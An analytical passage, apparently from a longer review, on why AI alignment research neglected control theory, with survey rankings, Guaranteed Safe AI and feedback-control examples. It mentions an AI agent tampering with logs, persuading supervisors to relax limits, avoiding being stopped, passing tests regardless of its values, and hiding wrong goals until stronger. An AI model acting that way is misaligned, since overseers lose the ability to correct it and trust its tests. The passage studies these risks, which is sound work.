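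Control theory came 72nd of the 76 areas that had enough ratings. It belonged to a category of theoretical work, for which about a dozen people rated each area, so the fairest comparison is within that category:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 53 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
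| Embedded agency (agents that reason about themselves as part of their environment) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Causal incentives (how an agent's causal beliefs shape what it has reason to do) | 2.90 | 2.90 | 71 |
| Control theory | 3.09 | 2.60 | 72 |

On average, the raters were neutral about the importance of control theory and doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A single sceptic can't explain the result, because control theory would still have come only 67th if one of the ten people who rated its tractability had given it a 5 instead of a 1. But ten or eleven people are a small sample of a field, and O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as directional.

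The wording of the question matters more than the sample size. Respondents read a description of AI systems "interacting with dynamic physical environments", so they were rating something close to a safety filter for robots, not one for chatbots or tool-using agents. A respondent could think these methods excellent for robots and still doubt that a robot will cause the next major disaster.

O'Brien and colleagues listed safe reinforcement learning separately, under safety in systems other than language models, with the robotics survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues as their example. This area and the other three in its category each received too few ratings to be scored. This suggests that few people with the relevant expertise answered. It doesn't show that the others thought the subject unimportant, since all six areas of fairness research also received too few ratings.

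"Control mechanisms for untrusted models", an area with a similar name, did much better. It came 15th, with 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, though only four people rated it. Researchers in this area, usually known as AI control, assume that a model may be working against its users and put monitors and other safeguards around it. A safety filter has much the same basic design, since it also has to work whatever the learner proposes.

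Alignment research and control theory both use the word "control" but share few methods. Perrier (2025) complains in *Out of Control* that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models and lacks the formal methods of the control literature. Russell and colleagues had earlier used "control" in another sense, to mean people's ability to correct a system after it has started running.

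### Guaranteed Safe AI

The main exception to this neglect is Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others published in 2024. The proposal has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification in that model. These correspond closely to the dynamics, the failure set and the certificate check in Lyapunov and reachability methods. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the approach in a research programme called Safeguarded AI.

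O'Brien and colleagues used the proposal as an example of work on verifiable architectures, the area that came 45th. Respondents disagreed about this area more than any other in the survey, with a variance of 2.63 in the ratings for importance and 2.97 in those for tractability. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance is about 4 when half the people choose 1 and the other half choose 5. The tractability ratings averaged 3.33, but with such a high variance, some experts evidently expected quick progress and others almost none.

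A quadrotor's model can be very simple, but a world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover computer networks, markets and people's reactions, and the proof would hold only to the extent that the model was accurate. However, the proposal can begin with narrow tasks, where the model is more manageable.

Perrier favours a less demanding guarantee than the purely deductive proofs that some versions of Guaranteed Safe AI might rely on. Stochastic control theory models the noise in a system and gives bounds that hold with high probability, which Perrier considers more practical for language models, whose outputs are partly random.

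### Harms that nobody can list

Amodei and colleagues gave one reason why a safe set may not be enough. Programmers can protect a robot helicopter by making it climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. An agent that runs a power grid could fail in so many ways that nobody could prepare for them all. Similarly, a designer can penalise a cleaning robot for breaking a vase, but may not think of every other kind of damage it could do.

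This is a good reason not to treat a failure set as a complete description of harm, but a much weaker reason not to use one at all. An agent that can't send money without confirmation is safer than one that can, even if it still has other ways to do damage. Baheri and Wei's certificate was useful in their tests even though it covers only irreversible tool calls. Robot engineers also work with incomplete failure sets, such as the quadrotor's, which did not include a person walking underneath.

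Alignment researchers looked for ways to avoid the list. The obvious way is to penalise any change to the environment, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot trained this way would also resist changes that other people make. They considered penalising an agent's *empowerment* instead, which measures how much its choices can influence what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or leave it alone. The penalty could also lead an agent to break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. A partial but explicit failure set looks better beside these alternatives than it does on its own.

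Engineers also no longer have to write every failure set by hand, because newer filters can learn them from labelled images or take them from instructions in ordinary language. These learned rules introduce errors of their own. Most of these methods appeared only in 2024 or later, so the objection was stronger when Amodei and colleagues set out their priorities than it is now.

### Missing states and dynamics

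Grid methods are already hard to use with six state variables, and a language model has billions of parameters. Perrier reports the objection that such systems are too large, too nonlinear and too prone to unexpected behaviour for control theory. The reply is that control theory includes methods for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds.

Methods for uncertain systems need either a limit on the uncertainty or a probability for each possibility. Flight data supplied this for the quadrotor, but nobody has an equally well-founded limit on how a language model's behaviour might change in a situation unlike its training.

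But a controller doesn't need a complete description of the system. A thermostat, for example, works without a model of the air currents in a room. Baheri and Wei used a short list of yes-or-no facts to describe an agent. A designer can often choose a small state that contains what matters for one kind of harm and leave the model's billions of parameters out of the calculation.

Some alignment methods are in effect standard controllers, developed without control theory. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues showed that popular methods for steering a language model through its activations are equivalent to *proportional control*, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the error, as in the policy $u = -0.4x$ from the first example. According to them, existing steering methods came mainly from empirical insight and lack theoretical guarantees of performance.

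The theory would have warned them of a weakness. Suppose a steady disturbance pushes the system outwards by 1 at every step:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) - 0.4\,x(t) + 1 = 0.8\,x(t) + 1$$

The system now settles at 5 instead of its target, because at 5 the correction exactly cancels the drift and the disturbance. Engineers usually fix this by adding a term that keeps growing as long as the error persists. Whether this would make a language model safer depends on whether the error in its activations corresponds to the behaviour people care about.

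The lack of a state and a dynamics model therefore explains why nobody has a strong guarantee for a language model, but not why people who were already steering these models seldom consulted the control theory literature.

### The turn to language models

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used a cleaning robot to illustrate AI safety problems. The later survey by O'Brien and colleagues gave particular attention to language models and drew its first list of topics largely from a review of those models' problems. As attention shifted to language models, methods developed for machines with positions and velocities were bound to receive less of it.

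This explanation doesn't fit the dates perfectly, because the neglect began before language models took over the field. In 2019, when reinforcement learning on simulated robots was still a major topic in AI safety, OpenAI's benchmark for safe exploration already left out Lyapunov and reachability methods, although Amodei was one of its authors.

Another possible reason is that many researchers were already working on safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues called it "arguably the most studied" of their five problems and referred readers to existing reviews. Anyone looking for a neglected problem would have had reason to choose another, such as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why alignment researchers cited the control literature approvingly and then worked on something else.

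### A system with the wrong aim

Research on safe exploration usually assumes that the reward function is correct and tries to prevent accidents while the agent learns. Many alignment researchers worry more about an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy, which concentrates on technical measures against misuse and misalignment. In the expert survey, tests for deception and scheming ranked third and oversight of AI agents fourth.

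A Lyapunov function proves that a system reaches its target, so it offers little help when the target is wrong. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could learn to switch off its camera, and that behavior would be stable.

Reachability analysis is different, because a safety filter doesn't depend on the learner's goal. It can contain even a hostile agent if the designer can describe the harm and the agent can't interfere with the filter. Baheri and Wei's filter did so in simulation. The worry about wrong aims is therefore a good explanation for why alignment researchers neglected stability proofs, but not for why they neglected filters.

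The condition about interference is serious, though. The quadrotor's learner could choose only the thrust, so it could not alter the motion-capture system or persuade an engineer to enlarge the safe set. A capable AI agent might be able to tamper with logs or persuade its supervisors to relax its limits. Russell and colleagues explain that it might try because an agent that selects the best actions for its task will also tend to avoid whatever would stop it from continuing. A reachability analysis could in principle include such actions, but the model would then have to predict how the agent's supervisors and their computers would respond.

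### Separate communities

Differences in training, conferences and funding probably played some part, but the early agendas are evidence against a strong version of this explanation. At least some of the people who shaped alignment research knew this literature or worked near the people who wrote it. Steinhardt had published on the verification of nonlinear systems. Amodei and colleagues cited two of Tomlin's papers on reachability and a paper by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig on tuning robots safely. Russell worked at Berkeley, as did Tomlin's group.

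Extending these methods to a new field takes time and students as well as knowledge of the literature. In robotics, the transfer depended on teams that worked mainly on these methods for years. Alignment research had no such team at first, and it was largely roboticists such as Bajcsy and Fisac who later applied reachability analysis to language models.

Funding could prolong the neglect. O'Brien and colleagues wrote partly for funders, and their recommendations for the next two years were tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for oversight and test environments with several agents. Few people will learn control theory for an area that ranks 72nd. How respondents were recruited may have reinforced the neglect, since most invitations went to researchers whose papers the survey's designers had chosen as examples, and a control theorist whose work the designers did not know had little chance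 to vote.

No evidence clearly shows how much each of these explanations mattered, and several reinforce one another. The timing gives some support to the two technical ones. Before language models became the field's main subject, Amodei and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could list every failure, and Russell and colleagues had already stressed how little a designer knows about the environment. Those reasons justified caution about guarantees but did not require researchers to avoid other uses of these methods.

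### Would feedback control help?

Supporters of control theory think this neglect has distorted how alignment researchers see their problem. Their argument concerns AI systems that keep learning after release or build their own successors. If small errors in such a system's values grow with each round, the first version would have to be almost perfect. The supporters compare this to trying to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. No launch could be accurate enough, and real spacecraft get there by correcting their course on the way.

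In the scalar example, let $x$ now stand for an AI system's deviation from its intended values, and suppose that it grows by a fifth with each new version. With the correction $u = -0.4x$ after each version, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.01 after twenty versions instead of growing to 38. The designer doesn't need to know the growth factor exactly, because the same correction shrinks the deviation for any factor between 0 and 1.4.

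Such a loop needs a way to measure the deviation and a way to reduce it. Safety tests and studies of a model's internal workings might measure it, and further training or steering could reduce it. The loop also has to be fast enough. In the example, the policy still works with measurements two steps old, but with measurements three steps old, its corrections come so late that the system swings back and forth ever more widely. AI developers have an advantage over quadrotor pilots here, because they can pause a model between rounds of training to test it.

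Critics reply that alignment researchers can measure neither the target nor the distance from it. Unlike a spacecraft's crew, who know where Mars is, people don't fully know what they want from an advanced AI system, and the system may influence what they come to want. There is also no instrument that reliably shows how far a model has strayed. If there were one, the critics add, developers could train the model until the reading was right, and they would hardly need control theory.

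The last step goes a little too far. Repeated training on a measurement is itself a feedback loop, and control theory can help to decide how strongly and how often to correct. But the main objection is sound, as the same example shows. If the instrument always reads 5 too high, the policy becomes

$$u = -0.4\,(x + 5)$$

and the system settles at −10. A better controller could bring the reading to zero, but the true deviation would then still be −5. The result is much worse if the model learns to pass the tests whatever its values are. The reading is then always zero, the controller does nothing, and the deviation grows by a fifth per version as if there were no feedback at all.

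The critics also doubt that the drift would be so smooth. A controller designed for small, gradual errors may fail if a model suddenly gains an ability that changes how it behaves. Some reject the idea of drift altogether. They fear that an early system already has the wrong goals and cooperates only because it is too weak to do otherwise. Its measured deviation would stay small until correction became impossible.

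Supporters can answer that today's models behave well enough to serve as a starting point, and that small deviations are easier to predict and correct than large ones. The disagreement is then about whether the tests remain trustworthy as models become more capable. Researchers can use control theory to determine how accurate and fast the measurements must be, but it can't provide the measurements themselves.

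Perrier argues more broadly that formal control theory should become central to alignment. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware at the bottom to society at the top, and asks which measurements and corrections are possible at each. One benefit would be to show how safeguards affect each other. For example, badly chosen training data in a middle layer could defeat a good output filter in the layer above.

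A toy model connects the layer for training with the layer for behaviour:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$$

Here $w_t$ contains the model's weights, $u_t$ is the training update, and $y_t$ is a safety measure such as a toxicity score. $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are noise, and $c$ is a list of known numbers that converts weights into a score. Standard control theory then gives the policy that best balances errors against the effort of correcting them. With a single weight and equal penalties on squared error and squared effort, the best policy removes about 62% of the remaining error at each step.

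The example also shows the difficulty that the critics raise. The control law Perrier gives pulls the weights towards zero and doesn't contain the desired score. The usual fix is to measure the weights by their distance from the right ones, which assumes that somebody knows them. In a real language model, no fixed list of numbers converts weights into a toxicity score, because the score also depends on what the user writes.

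Perrier anticipates a related objection, that a formal objective for human values would give an AI system an incentive to exploit the objective's flaws. The objection rests on Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Perrier replies that this problem affects every method that optimises something, and that control theory at least has tools for the worst case.

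The first half of the reply is right, and the objection is no reason to prefer a less formal method with the same flaw. The second half assumes too much, because a worst-case method protects only against errors up to some limit, such as the quadrotor's disturbance bound. To protect against a badly chosen objective in the same way, an engineer would need a limit on how far the objective can depart from what people want, and Perrier does not explain how to find one.
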